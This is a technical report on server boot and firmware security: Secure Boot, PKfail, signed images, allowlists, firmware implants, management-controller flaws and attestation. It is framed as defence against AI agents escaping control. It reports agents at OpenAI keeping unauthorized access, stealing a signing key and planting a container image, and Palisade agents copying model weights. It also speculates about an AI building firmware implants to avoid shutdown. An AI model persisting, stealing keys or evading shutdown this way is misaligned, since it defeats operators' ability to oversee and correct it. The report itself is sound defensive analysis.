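Revocation cannot help when an attacker has the platform key. The attacker can approve new key exchange keys, then use them to add entries to the allowed list or remove entries from the revoked list.

In July 2024 Binarly reported that hundreds of products had shipped with a platform key meant only for testing. The key came from American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to many PC makers and expected each of them to replace it. Some of the test certificates had "DO NOT TRUST" in the issuer's name. The private half of one key had appeared in a public code repository, in a file protected by a four-character password. An employee of a contract manufacturer had apparently uploaded it. TechSpot dates that leak to 2022, so the key may have been public for well over a year before Binarly's report.

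Binarly called the problem PKfail and listed almost 900 affected devices. It also searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found untrusted platform keys in more than 10% of them, and in 8% of those from the most recent four years. The earliest affected firmware came out in May 2012 and the latest in June 2024. TechSpot reports that follow-up scans also found test keys in voting machines, medical devices and cash machines. A later count reached 972 models, of which about 490 used the leaked key. The other models are in less immediate danger because nobody is known to have published their private keys, which AMI or another supplier shared with its partners.

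Fixing it takes either new firmware from each manufacturer or a tool, hosted by CERT/CC, that replaces the platform key. Some Dell products were already safe because Dell's code replaced the test key during start-up, but the firmware of at least one Dell desktop lacked that step. The problem arose because some PC makers forgot to change one default value over a period of twelve years, not because of a flaw in the cryptography.

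### Certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011 and expired this year: the key exchange certificate on 24 June, the one for outside developers on 27 June, and the one for the Windows loader on 19 October. UEFI firmware ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature. If it did not, a large share of the world's PCs would have failed to start in the same few months. ESET notes that every loader signed under an expired certificate therefore remains trusted unless somebody revokes the loader or the certificate.

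Once the old certificates expire, machines without the replacements issued in 2023 still start normally and install ordinary Windows updates, but according to Microsoft they can no longer receive updates to the boot manager or the revoked list. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported on 24 October that this now applied to any machine without the new certificates. Such a machine will continue to accept any loader found to be vulnerable from now on. Most Windows PCs should get the new certificates automatically, so the machines left without them will tend to be old or neglected, and those are also the easiest to break into by other means.

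### What Secure Boot would stop an AI from doing

Suppose an AI agent has taken over a server's operating system, as agents did at OpenAI in July 2026. If Secure Boot is working properly, the agent cannot make the server start from its own version of the loader or kernel. If the kernel enforces signatures on its modules, the agent also cannot install its own driver through the normal route. Changes it makes only in the running kernel's memory disappear at the next restart. A reinstalled server will therefore start with the code its operators approved, provided they keep the revocation list up to date and the firmware is sound.

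Secure Boot would not have affected most of what the agents at OpenAI did to keep their access. They relied on accounts, plugins and tokens that worked within genuine software, long after start-up, and Secure Boot does not check whether an account should exist. Nor would it have affected the copies of Qwen that Palisade's agents installed.

Secure Boot offers even less protection on machines that somebody else controls. It was not designed to restrict a machine's legitimate owner or anyone renting it. A model copied to a rented server can run on any popular Linux distribution, which already has the signatures Secure Boot requires. The owner of a home computer can switch Secure Boot off in the firmware menu.

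An AI developer can do considerably better than the defaults on its own servers. Revocation is difficult largely because ordinary PCs accept thousands of boot programs from many publishers. A company that starts all its servers with the same loader can install its own platform key and approve only that loader. The eleven old shims would then fail the check even if the revoked list omitted them. The NSA notes that some particularly sensitive machines may each have their own platform key. This improves security, but every change to the key exchange keys then needs a separate signature for each machine.

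Add-in cards, such as GPUs and network cards, carry small drivers called option ROMs, which the firmware runs during start-up. Microsoft's 2011 certificate for outside developers covered both these drivers and other companies' loaders, so an operator who removed it to keep out old shims might also have prevented the cards from starting properly. Microsoft split the 2023 replacement into two certificates, which now lets an operator accept the cards' drivers without accepting the loaders.

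A company that signs its own boot software must also protect its private signing key. Agents could steal that key from a build server much as they stole the package server's key at OpenAI, with worse results. Binarly recommends keeping platform keys in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the key. This prevents copying, but an agent that can send requests to the module might still get the module to sign something, so somebody other than the agent has to approve each request.

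### Carrying the check further up

Operators who want to control what runs after the kernel have two main tools. One is a signed, read-only system image, which covers the whole operating system with a single signature. Linux supports this through dm-verity, which Android phones use. The builder divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. A hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 fit into one block. The builder then hashes these blocks of hashes, and repeats this until only one block is left. A 4-gigabyte image has about a million blocks of data, which need 8,192 blocks of hashes, then 64, then one. The builder signs the hash of that final block.

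When the system reads a block of data, the kernel needs at most four hash calculations to confirm that the block belongs to the signed image. If even one bit has changed, the read fails. An agent with administrator rights therefore can't alter the system's programs on disk and have the changes work after a restart. But servers also need somewhere to write logs, results and downloaded files, and an agent can leave its own programs there.

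The other tool, a list of permitted programs called an allowlist, deals with those. Before any program starts, the kernel computes its hash or checks its signature and refuses to run it unless it is on the list. On such a server, Palisade's agents could have copied the weights but would have needed an approved program to run them. However, some approved programs exist to run other people's instructions. Python, the language in which most AI research is written, runs whatever instructions it reads from a text file. An allowlist that includes Python therefore in effect approves every Python script, unless the operator restricts scripts separately. Likewise, approving an inference program does not limit which weights it loads.

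These tools are poorly suited to research clusters. A bank's cash machine runs the same few programs for years, but at an AI company, hundreds of people may change their code several times a day, try out new libraries, and compile new GPU routines while an experiment is running. Having someone approve each version would halt the work. Automatic approval avoids the delay but lets anyone who can submit code get it signed, including AI agents at companies where they write much of the code.

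It helps to set different rules for inference servers, scaffold servers and execution servers, a division used by Redwood Research. Inference servers hold the weights and run one program that changes perhaps every few days or weeks, so a read-only image and a strict allowlist are practical. Execution servers have to run whatever an agent writes, but they do not need the weights. Training clusters are harder to secure because they hold the weights and also run experimental code. Developers could still require signatures on container images there. At OpenAI, agents placed their own image in the store under a trusted name, and a signature check on the contents would have rejected it unless the agents had also obtained the signing key.

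### Finding flaws and proving there are none

All these checks depend on the checking code being correct, and AI has made it much easier to search that code for mistakes. In March 2025 Microsoft reported that its researchers had used an AI assistant, Security Copilot, alongside conventional tools to find 11 flaws in the open-source boot loader GRUB 2 and another nine in U-Boot and Barebox, open-source loaders that start many small devices. An attacker could use the GRUB 2 flaws to get around Secure Boot, while exploiting the others would probably require physical access.

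GRUB 2 is a promising place to look for exploitable memory errors. It is written in C, which leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and it reads image files, fonts, network traffic and many disk formats. It also runs before the operating system has set up the protections that make such errors harder to exploit.

The AI's contribution in 2025 was modest. When the researchers asked the AI assistant for the five most pressing problems in one part of the code, three were false alarms and one could not be exploited. The fifth was real, and the assistant then helped them find the same mistake elsewhere. Microsoft estimated that the assistant saved them about a week. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier wrote "Nothing major here" about the flaws themselves but thought it impressive that an AI system could do this at all.

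By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. Few of these vulnerabilities are likely to be in boot software, and some of the disclosures were recent, so the patched share should rise. Still, developers are struggling to keep up. When a signed boot program is patched, somebody also has to revoke the old version on every machine. Version-based revocation makes this more manageable, since one increase in GRUB's generation number can cover all 11 flaws.

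AI can also help show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof covers every input within stated limits, while conventional testing can only try many inputs and look for crashes. Such proofs used to take experts years for a single program. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the project's proofs came to 180 million lines, which is far more than people could read.

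A separate program, the proof checker, goes through each step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step fails, so nobody has to read the proof itself. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an especially good task for language models, because an invented step does no harm if the checker catches it. People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes and decide whether it is the one they need, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong property.

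The proofs for these libraries establish a fairly narrow claim. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that 239 small test programs built from the libraries finish without crashing or making a memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Firmware runs without Linux underneath, and most servers have Intel, AMD or Arm processors, so boot software would need a different model and new proofs.

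The properties still suit boot software. Nine of the 11 GRUB 2 flaws were memory or arithmetic errors of roughly the kind that such proofs exclude. The proofs would not have caught the other two, a comparison whose timing could reveal secret information and a command that the developers should have disabled. Because the proofs concern compiled code, they can also apply to the exact bytes that a publisher signs, so a loader could come with evidence of how it behaves as well as of who approved it.

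A proof about a new loader does not fix the old ones, though, and it would not have prevented PKfail, where the software worked as written but relied on the wrong key. In the near term, AI-assisted searching for flaws therefore puts ordinary PCs at greater risk, because they accept years' worth of old signed programs and depend on a slow process to withdraw them. An AI developer that approves a single loader on its own servers is in a much better position, because it can replace that loader with a verified one and stop accepting anything else. Boot ROMs may gain the most from machine-checked proofs, because they are small enough to verify thoroughly and cannot be corrected after the chip leaves the factory.

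## Firmware signing, write protection and recovery

Secure Boot is only as secure as the firmware that carries it out, which most PCs and servers store on a small flash chip on the main board. Manufacturers have to keep this chip rewritable because firmware has bugs and needs updates. The difficulty is allowing only the manufacturer's updates, even when an intruder has full control of the operating system.

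The standard advice on securing firmware is NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018), which recommends protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that happen anyway, and recovering from them quickly and securely. The guidelines are not law, but buyers can use them to decide what to demand from suppliers. According to Electronic Design, they cover the firmware of a server's management controller as well as its main firmware.

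### Keeping unapproved code off the chip

A manufacturer signs each firmware update, and the machine checks the signature before installing it. Other software can bypass that check if it can write directly to the flash chip. To prevent this, the chipset, which carries data between the processor and the flash chip, can block writes. The firmware turns this lock on early in start-up, and it normally stays on until the next restart. Even an administrator cannot turn it off from the running operating system.

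On many boards, however, the lock works only if the manufacturer configures it correctly. ESET's *LoJax* (2018), a study of a firmware implant, explains that the hardware's write protections are off by default and that the firmware has to switch them on. One older lock also had a weakness that let attackers bypass it. Intel added a stronger lock to its chipsets from about 2008, but the firmware has to enable that too. These locks do not stop someone who opens the case and connects their own equipment to the chip, though an AI agent working over a network would need a person's help to do that.

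Old firmware keeps its valid signature, just as old boot programs do. Many boards therefore store a minimum security version in fuses or protected memory and reject anything older. Manufacturers tend to raise this minimum sparingly, because customers sometimes need to return to an earlier release when a new one causes problems, and an increase stored in fuses can't be undone.

Better-protected machines also keep a spare copy of the firmware where the operating system cannot write to it. Without this copy, a power cut during an update can leave the machine unable to start.

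### An update and a recovery

Suppose a server runs version 7 of its firmware, keeps a spare copy of the same version, and rejects any version below 6. The manufacturer releases version 8 to fix a serious flaw. Designs differ, but a careful update goes roughly as follows.

1. An administrator's tool puts the new file in a holding area and restarts the server. The tool cannot write to the protected part of the flash chip.
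2. Early in start-up, before the lock goes on, the existing firmware hashes the file, checks the manufacturer's signature and confirms that 8 is not below 6. If any check fails, it discards the file and continues with version 7.
3. The firmware writes version 8 to the chip, reads it back to make sure that the hash still matches, and restarts.
4. Once the server has started normally, the firmware replaces the spare copy with version 8 and raises the minimum to 8.

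The server raises the minimum only after version 8 has started successfully, because if version 8 failed after the minimum was raised, the only other copy would be version 7, which the server would now refuse. If it never raised the minimum, an intruder could reinstall version 7 and use the old flaw. An agent with administrator rights could start an update or hold one back, but it could not install its own firmware this way unless it had the signing key or found a mistake in the checking code.

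If an intruder gets past the lock and alters the main copy, some servers can recover using a separate security chip that starts first and keeps the main processor from running while it checks the firmware. When the main copy does not match the signed version, the chip checks the spare. If the spare is good, the chip copies it over the altered firmware, records what happened and lets the processor start. Ideally it first saves the altered version for investigators, because overwriting it may destroy the only sign of a break-in.

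Intel's Boot Guard can stop altered firmware from running but cannot repair it. Without a recovery system, somebody has to reprogram the chip or replace the board. In a data centre, an intruder who can damage the firmware can therefore disable thousands of servers without getting any malicious code to run.

A recovery restores only the firmware. Operators still have to re-image the disks, close the flaw that let the intruder in and replace any stolen passwords. They should repair the firmware before they re-image, since malicious firmware can put its files back on a freshly installed disk. Firmware settings also need to be checked, but the manufacturer cannot supply one signed hash that covers them all because owners change them legitimately.

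### Four implants on the main board

Before 2018, leaked documents had shown that firmware implants existed, but according to ESET nobody had published a case with a real victim. Four implants became public over the next four years, the first reported by ESET. *MosaicRegressor*, from the Russian security company Kaspersky, described the second in October 2020, and Kaspersky also published the main accounts of the other two.

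| Implant | Made public | Likely operator | Known infected machines | How long it went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoJax | September 2018 | Sednit, also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear | At least one | Unknown, but related malware was in use by early 2017 |
| MosaicRegressor | October 2020 | A Chinese-speaking group | Two | Infections date from 2019 |
| MoonBounce | January 2022 | APT41, a Chinese-speaking group | One | Unknown, but its operators' servers were active by March 2020 |
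| CosmicStrand | July 2022 | A Chinese-speaking group | More than one | In use from 2016, first spotted in 2017 |

LoJax imitated LoJack, an anti-theft program with a component in the firmware of many laptops, which lets it come back after a thief reinstalls Windows or replaces the disk. LoJax was also in the firmware, so it survived both. Its targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe, and most of them probably received only ordinary malware that runs under Windows. ESET found LoJax without the group's other tools on a couple of machines, and inferred that it served as a way back into the network if the group lost its other access.

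ESET recovered LoJax's installation tool and found that the tool could not write to a modern board whose write locks were properly set. If the attackers used the same version of the tool, the victim's firmware either left the locks off or ran on a chipset from before about 2008. Secure Boot would not have helped, but Boot Guard would have prevented the machine from starting if it had been available and properly configured.

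Kaspersky could not work out how the attackers behind MosaicRegressor had overwritten the firmware. They might have used a USB stick with physical access to the machines, or done it remotely. Between 2017 and 2019, several dozen diplomats and non-governmental organisations, all with some connection to North Korea, received malware from the same family. Only two of these victims had the firmware implant, which wrote the malware back to the disk if someone deleted it.

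MoonBounce was harder to notice than LoJax and MosaicRegressor because its makers changed an existing firmware component instead of adding new ones, and because the chain of infection it started left nothing on the disk. It survived even if the disk was formatted or replaced. Kaspersky assumes that the attackers installed it remotely but lacks the evidence to show how. The company's scanner detected the implant in spring 2021, and its researchers learned of it from the scanner's logs at the end of that year.

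Of the implants, CosmicStrand went longest without a full public account. The Chinese company Qihoo 360 spotted it in 2017 (Paganini, 2022, *CosmicStrand, a new sophisticated UEFI firmware rootkit linked to China*), but Kaspersky's detailed analysis came five years later. It infected Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards with Intel's H81 chipset and, like the other implants, survived reinstallation of the operating system. Qihoo's report suggested that one buyer might have received an infected board from a second-hand seller. Kaspersky could not confirm this, according to the extract in MalwareTips' *CosmicStrand*.

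Nobody knows how attackers installed MosaicRegressor, MoonBounce and CosmicStrand, so nobody can say with confidence which lock or update check failed. But all the altered firmware started, so the machines either had no hardware check or had one that was off, was faulty or did not cover the altered part. In 2022 Kaspersky researcher Mark Lechtik said that manufacturers were only gradually adopting Boot Guard and similar technologies.

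Removing such an implant usually means rewriting the flash chip or replacing the board. ESET says an ordinary firmware update may be enough if it overwrites the entire region containing the implant. Kaspersky's products detect these implants but do not remove them automatically, because rewriting firmware is risky and the method differs by machine. A protected spare copy of the firmware would make removal much more routine.

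### What nobody has found

LoJax, MosaicRegressor and MoonBounce are known to have infected about four machines in total. The number could be small because firmware implants are rare or because few people look for them. ESET confirmed the LoJax case with a new firmware scanner, and Kaspersky found the other two with a scanner it had built into its products at the start of 2019. An implant on a machine without such a scanner was unlikely to be recorded. HITB's *Discovery of new UEFI rootkit exposes an ugly truth*, a repost of a 2022 press report, also notes that the firmware chip is hard to inspect.

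The known cases also leave out blocked attempts, because when a lock stops an attacker from writing to the chip, there is no implant to find. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the protections work. They are mainly evidence about espionage against a few chosen organisations, and much weaker evidence about how an attacker trying to persist on as many machines as possible would behave.

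Kaspersky gives three reasons why firmware implants are rarely found: security companies see little of what happens in firmware, implants are difficult to get onto the chip, and attackers do not want to expose valuable tools. There may be many more implants than the known ones if the main reason is that security companies see little, but the true number may be close to the known one if the other two reasons matter more. The public evidence is not enough to tell which is the case.

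### Cisco's firewalls

A good test of firmware checks would expose two groups of machines, identical except for the checks, to the same attackers. The closest real case is an espionage campaign against Cisco firewalls, which filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

Cisco (2025) reported in September that attackers had broken into older models in its ASA 5500-X series and had in some cases altered the boot firmware, so that they kept access through restarts and software upgrades. Cisco had found altered firmware only on models designed before it introduced Secure Boot and its Trust Anchor technology, which together provide a trust root.

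*ED 25-03*, an emergency directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, stated that Secure Boot on Cisco's newer Firepower devices would detect this particular change, and that the attackers had been able to alter the older firmware since at least 2024. CISA calls the affected memory read-only, but the attackers evidently could rewrite it, so it did not protect the firmware as a true boot ROM would.

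The models also differed in other ways. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that the targeted models came out in 2012 and that Cisco announced their end of life in 2020. They ran two older software series. Some of the newer models had a different architecture, so the attackers would have needed to adapt their tools. The versions that NCSC analysed were fully patched at the time, so poor maintenance is not the whole explanation.

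The best comparison is within the 5500-X series. Models such as the 5508-X and 5516-X have a trust root and remained in support until August 2026, while support for the affected models ended between August 2022 and September 2025. As of September 2025, Cisco had seen no successful break-in of any kind on a model with a trust root. The firmware check could not explain this, because it acts only after an intruder has got in and changed the firmware. At that point, the comparison therefore gave little evidence of how well the check worked.

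In April 2026 it became clear that the attackers had in fact broken into some of the newer devices. CISA had noticed suspicious connections from a federal agency's Firepower firewall and found an implant called Firestarter, according to CyberScoop. The attackers had installed it before 25 September 2025, and SecurityWeek reports that it survived the clean-up that followed. CISA (2026) warned that they could use it to return without exploiting the original flaws again.

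| | Older 5500-X models | 5500-X models with a trust root | Firepower and Secure Firewall devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust root | No | Yes | Yes |
| Break-ins known in September 2025 | Yes | None | None |
| Altered boot firmware | In some cases | None seen | None seen |
| Firestarter in the operating system | Not affected | Not affected | Several product series affected |

The Firestarter implant sits in the base operating system, above the firmware. A normal restart did not remove it, but cutting the power did. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, therefore told providers to unplug affected devices. Cisco advised customers to re-image the devices and preferred this to cutting the power, because a sudden loss of power can damage their data. It also told customers to replace every password, certificate and key on a compromised device.

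This makes the comparison more informative than it was in 2025. Cisco's threat research team, Talos, attributes Firestarter to the group behind the earlier attacks and found considerable overlap between its code and the older implant's. The group therefore had access to both kinds of device. It altered the firmware on devices that did not check it and used the operating system on devices that did. The trust root is a plausible reason for the difference, but so is the extra work of adapting the firmware implant to other hardware, and the published evidence does not distinguish between the two.

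The trust root did not stop the group from keeping access for months. Cisco's September 2025 releases automatically checked the boot firmware of five older models and removed the deeper implant when they found it. The shallower implant, Firestarter, survived the upgrades issued at the same time because nobody yet knew to look for it. A deeper implant is harder to remove by routine means, but it may not last longer once the manufacturer knows about it and can write a removal tool.

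### Whether an AI would use this layer

Firmware differs between models, and past cases show that this has limited human attackers. ESET found that the LoJax installation tool was tailored to one firmware image and could not easily be used on another machine. CosmicStrand worked on boards with a particular chipset. Well-resourced groups put implants on a few known machines and used ordinary malware on the rest.

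Mistakes are also risky for the intruder. Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand* warns that the slightest programming error in this kind of malware can crash the whole machine. An intruder who breaks the firmware loses access to that machine and gives an engineer a reason to examine it. Software that crashes under an operating system can often restart, but a server with broken firmware may need someone to repair it in person.

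However, AI could supply much of the skilled labour this work requires. A person might spend months on one board, while many copies of an AI agent could study different boards at once. AI tools have already found flaws in boot loaders such as GRUB 2, and Kaspersky suspects that CosmicStrand's makers used an automated program to alter firmware images. LoJax and MosaicRegressor both reused code leaked from Hacking Team, a surveillance company, which suggests that some of the work carries over from one computer model to another.

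None of this shows that an AI agent could produce a working implant for many kinds of machine. Finding a mistake in source code is a different task from changing compiled firmware so that it still runs on real hardware. An agent would also have trouble testing its changes, since emulators only partly imitate a board and the agent might have no spare boards to break. The idea that AI agents could produce implants for hundreds of machine models is therefore a conjecture, but it is reasonable to plan for it given how quickly AI has improved at related tasks.

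The idea that AI would make attackers less cautious is also conjecture. Human groups have reason to use their best firmware tools sparingly, because discovery can ruin an expensive investment. An AI that could make a replacement in a few days would lose less if the tool were discovered. But an AI trying to avoid shutdown might still be cautious, because it might care more about being noticed than about losing the tool.

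An attacker that keeps trying will not produce a valid signature if the scheme is sound, but it might find a mistake in the code that checks signatures, or a board whose manufacturer did not enable write protection. ESET recommends CHIPSEC, an open-source tool that tests whether a machine's firmware protections are configured correctly. A company could run such tests on every server model it owns and use AI to help find flaws in its firmware before an intruder does.

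Variety between hardware models protects an AI developer's data centre less than it protects the world's PCs, because a data centre may have thousands of identical servers. An implant that worked on one would probably work on the others. But identical servers should also have identical firmware, apart from their settings, so the operator can check each server's firmware against a known good hash and quickly find any that differ. The check has to use a reading that the firmware cannot falsify, such as one taken by a separate security chip.

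## Firmware in the server's other chips

The main board's firmware chip is one of dozens of places in a server that hold rewritable code. Disks, network cards and power supplies each contain a small processor with its own firmware, and so does every accelerator, the kind of chip (usually a GPU) that does the arithmetic for AI models. Secure Boot covers very little of this code. It checks the drivers that add-in cards supply for start-up, but not the firmware that runs on the cards themselves.

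### Inside an AI server

A typical AI server has eight accelerators, a few switch chips that connect them, about ten network cards, about as many disks, and six or so power supplies. It also has a management controller, or BMC, a separate small computer that administrators use to run the server remotely. Designs vary, but this adds up to roughly 40 parts with their own firmware.

| Part | What altered firmware could reach | Effect of re-imaging the main disk |
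|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Power, console, operating system installation, other parts' firmware | None |
| Disks | Everything the server stores on that disk | Replaces the files but not the disk's firmware |
| Network cards | Traffic through the card, and main memory unless the server restricts access | None, even on cards that run their own operating system |
| Accelerators | Weights and data in the accelerator's memory, and main memory unless the server restricts access | Replaces any firmware that the driver loads at each start, but not what the card stores |
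| Switch chips | Data passing between accelerators | None |
| Power supplies | The server's electricity, but normally no data | None |

Network cards and accelerators read and write main memory directly, because going through the processor would be too slow. Servers have hardware called an IOMMU that can confine each device to the memory assigned to it, if the operator has turned it on and configured it properly.

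The main processor can also protect itself by treating a part as untrusted. Secure Boot and signed, read-only system images already do this for programs loaded from a disk. If the processor encrypts data before writing it, the disk never holds that data in readable form. These precautions work much less well against the management controller, because it is designed to control the server.

### Attacks and demonstrations

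Researchers have published many more ways to alter or take over these parts than attackers are known to have used.

| Case | Part | Made public | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation group's disk firmware | Disks from most large makers | February 2015 | Espionage against a few victims |
| Cloudborne | Management controllers in rented servers | 2019 | Demonstrated only |
| iLOBleed | HPE management controllers | December 2021 | Wiping servers, from 2020 |
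| AMI MegaRAC flaw | Management controllers | March 2025 | Attacks confirmed in June 2025, without details |
| Supermicro signature-check flaws | Management controllers | 2025 and January 2026 | Demonstrated only |
| runZero's findings | Management controllers and power equipment | August 2026 | Demonstrated only |

The oldest case involves disk firmware. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) described an espionage group, active since at least 2001, whose malware could replace the firmware of hard disks and solid-state disks. Kaspersky recovered two versions of the tool, apparently built in 2010 and 2013. The first worked on six categories of disk and the second on twelve.

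The tool gave the group a hidden storage area on the disk that survived formatting and reinstalling the operating system. Kaspersky did not know everything the altered firmware did, but thought it could in theory infect a newly installed system. Checking a disk for altered firmware was close to impossible, because any request to read the firmware went through the firmware itself. Kaspersky thought it easier and cheaper to discard a suspect disk than to repair it.

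The group seems to have used this tool sparingly. Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group worldwide and found the disk tool on only a few of them. It estimated that developing such firmware takes months and millions in investment, partly because each disk model is different and the manufacturer's internal documents are nearly impossible to obtain.

### The controller that administrators rely on

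A management controller has its own processor, operating system and network address, and it works even when the main server is off. Administrators use it to cut the power, reinstall the operating system and update firmware. An intruder who takes it over therefore controls the tools that administrators would use to remove the intruder.

In December 2021 the Tehran security company Amnpardaz reported an implant, iLOBleed, in the management controllers that HPE sells under the name iLO. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), Amnpardaz had investigated several break-ins in Iran since 2020 in which the intruder hid in the controller and kept access when the victim reinstalled the operating system. When an administrator tried to update the controller, the implant displayed a fake update and then a false version number. The imitation looked out of date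 because HPE had considerably redesigned the real pages.

The intruders used the implant to wipe the servers' disks at intervals, so a victim who reinstalled everything would lose it again. Amnpardaz considered this a blatant mistake because the destruction drew attention to an expensive tool. A less destructive intruder would have been harder to find, and few security products could inspect a controller.

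HPE (2022) linked the implant to a flaw in its older iLO 4 controllers that it had patched in 2017, three years before the first known break-ins. The Record notes that nobody had established how the implant reached the controllers. Administrators are often slow to patch such controllers. One reason, according to Mark Stockley of the security company ThreatDown, is that they worry a failed update will cut off their remote access to a machine they cannot easily visit (Expert Insights, *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone*, 2026).

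The most relevant case for rented hardware is Cloudborne, a 2019 demonstration by the firmware security company Eclypsium. Some cloud providers rent out whole physical servers instead of virtual machines. Eclypsium showed that malicious controller firmware installed during one customer's rental could remain when the next customer took over. Wiping the disks would not remove it, and the new customer had no easy way to detect it.

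### Flaws found in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the controller software that the firmware supplier AMI sells to server makers. The flaw gave an outsider full administrator access without a password. On 25 June CISA (2025) added it to the catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first management controller flaw on that list. CISA named no victims and did not describe what the attackers did. The listing is good evidence that somebody has broken into controllers this way, but not that they altered any firmware.

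Eclypsium warns that such access would let an intruder change firmware elsewhere in the server, damage the hardware with excess voltage, or put the server in a restart loop that staff could end only by going to the machine. A controller's traffic still crosses a network that the operator can watch, so the company, which sells firmware security products, overstates the danger when it says that network monitoring cannot detect these intruders.

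The flaws in Supermicro's controllers are in the signature check on updates. Supermicro patched one early in 2025, but TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025) reports that Binarly then found a way around the patch and a separate flaw in other products. Supermicro issued fixes that September, but Binarly later found that one of them was incomplete too. In January 2026 Supermicro announced two more flaws that could let an attacker install modified firmware, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026* (2026).

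In the attack Binarly describes, someone tricks the controller's administrator into installing the altered update. The flaws therefore matter mostly because they help an intruder persist after gaining administrator access or using someone else's. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), the official record of one of the January flaws, lists no known exploitation, nor does MITRE's record of one from September. Still, three rounds of fixes in about a year suggest that the update check was badly designed, and operators would be unwise to rely on it alone.

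In the summer of 2026, the data-centre security company Lava found 36,872 controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 24,650 of them leaked information that an attacker could use to work out a password, because of a weakness published in 2013. Supermicro had given each newer controller its own factory password, but Lava could recover one in about an hour. It confirmed this on two systems at a US provider of GPU servers that allowed such testing. Lava also found that an attacker had already left a ransom demand on the login page of one exposed HPE controller.

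At two security conferences in August, HD Moore of runZero presented a much longer list of flaws. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports 123 flaws across eight vendors and says most are unpatched. Some of the affected controllers managed servers with a million dollars' worth of GPUs and had a web login that required no password. TechSpot reports that one group of flaws affects NVIDIA systems whose controller software derives from OpenBMC, an open-source project. None of these accounts describes an attack that used the new flaws.

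Published counts of controllers exposed to the public internet differ. TechSpot reports that runZero found 75,000 with the password weakness from 2013, but Kerner reports 23,000 to 25,000 for the same research, and Lava's separate count supports the lower figure. A competent AI developer would not leave its controllers on the public internet, so runZero's scan of 126,761 controllers inside corporate networks is a better guide to ordinary practice. Nearly 29% of those had at least one critical flaw.

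### Trust roots for each chip

The separate security chips that check a server's main firmware before it starts can do the same for the firmware in its other components. Google's Titan and Microsoft's Cerberus are trust root chips of this general kind that the companies developed for their own data centres.

Separate chips on the main board vary in quality between manufacturers and are little help to a buyer who wants each processor or accelerator to prove its own identity. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, introduced Caliptra to address this. It is a trust root that chip designers can build into their own products. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as the founding companies, and processors, GPUs and solid-state disks as the intended products. The hardware design and firmware are both public,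 so outsiders can check them for mistakes. The designers also kept its functions to a minimum, which leaves less code that could contain mistakes. ABI Research dates version 2.1 to October 2025.

OpenTitan, which Google and its partners began in 2019, is another open-source trust root. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, cites Google's announcement that OpenTitan had begun shipping in two Dell Chromebooks and says Google planned to use it in its data centres later in 2026.

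Current accelerators contain trust roots, though not necessarily open ones. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the one in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, a dedicated processor that starts from unchangeable memory inside the GPU before any other firmware may run. Hopper boards also have a separate trust root chip, which makes its check first, according to *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum. NVIDIA helped to found Caliptra, but these GPUs use NVIDIA's own design. Axiado already sells a chip that includes Caliptra, but it is a security chip for servers rather than an accelerator.

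### How a component reports its firmware

Blocking altered firmware protects one component at a time. An operator with thousands of servers also needs to know which firmware each component is running. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is an industry standard for requesting this information from components. A management controller might use it to check a network card as follows.

1. The controller requests the card's certificate and confirms that it leads back to the card's manufacturer.
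2. It sends the card a new random number and asks for the hashes of its firmware.
3. The card's trust root signs the hashes and the random number together, using a private key that the rest of the card cannot read.
4. The controller checks the signature and compares the hashes with those the manufacturer has published.

The random number prevents anyone from altering the firmware and then resending a good report recorded earlier. The private key has to be out of the ordinary firmware's reach, and the trust root has to compute the hashes itself. Otherwise, altered firmware could sign the hashes the operator expects, and SPDM could miss the change.

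NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support in its ConnectX-7 to ConnectX-9 network cards and in its newest switch chip for connecting accelerators. Some NVIDIA systems also have separate trust root chips for the management controller, the main processor's firmware and the switch chips. Each trust root chip reports on itself and on the part it protects, and NVIDIA publishes the expected hashes.

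The management controller collects the reports from those separate chips, although it has a worse public security record than any other part of the server. An intruder in the controller could withhold a report but not forge its signature, so the signatures largely solve this problem as long as the operator checks them on a different machine and treats a missing report as a failure.

The manufacturer issues the certificates, so they show who made a card but not whether it belongs in a particular data centre. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists an October talk by engineers from Google and AMD on letting operators add their own certificates through SPDM, which had lacked some of the commands needed to do this.

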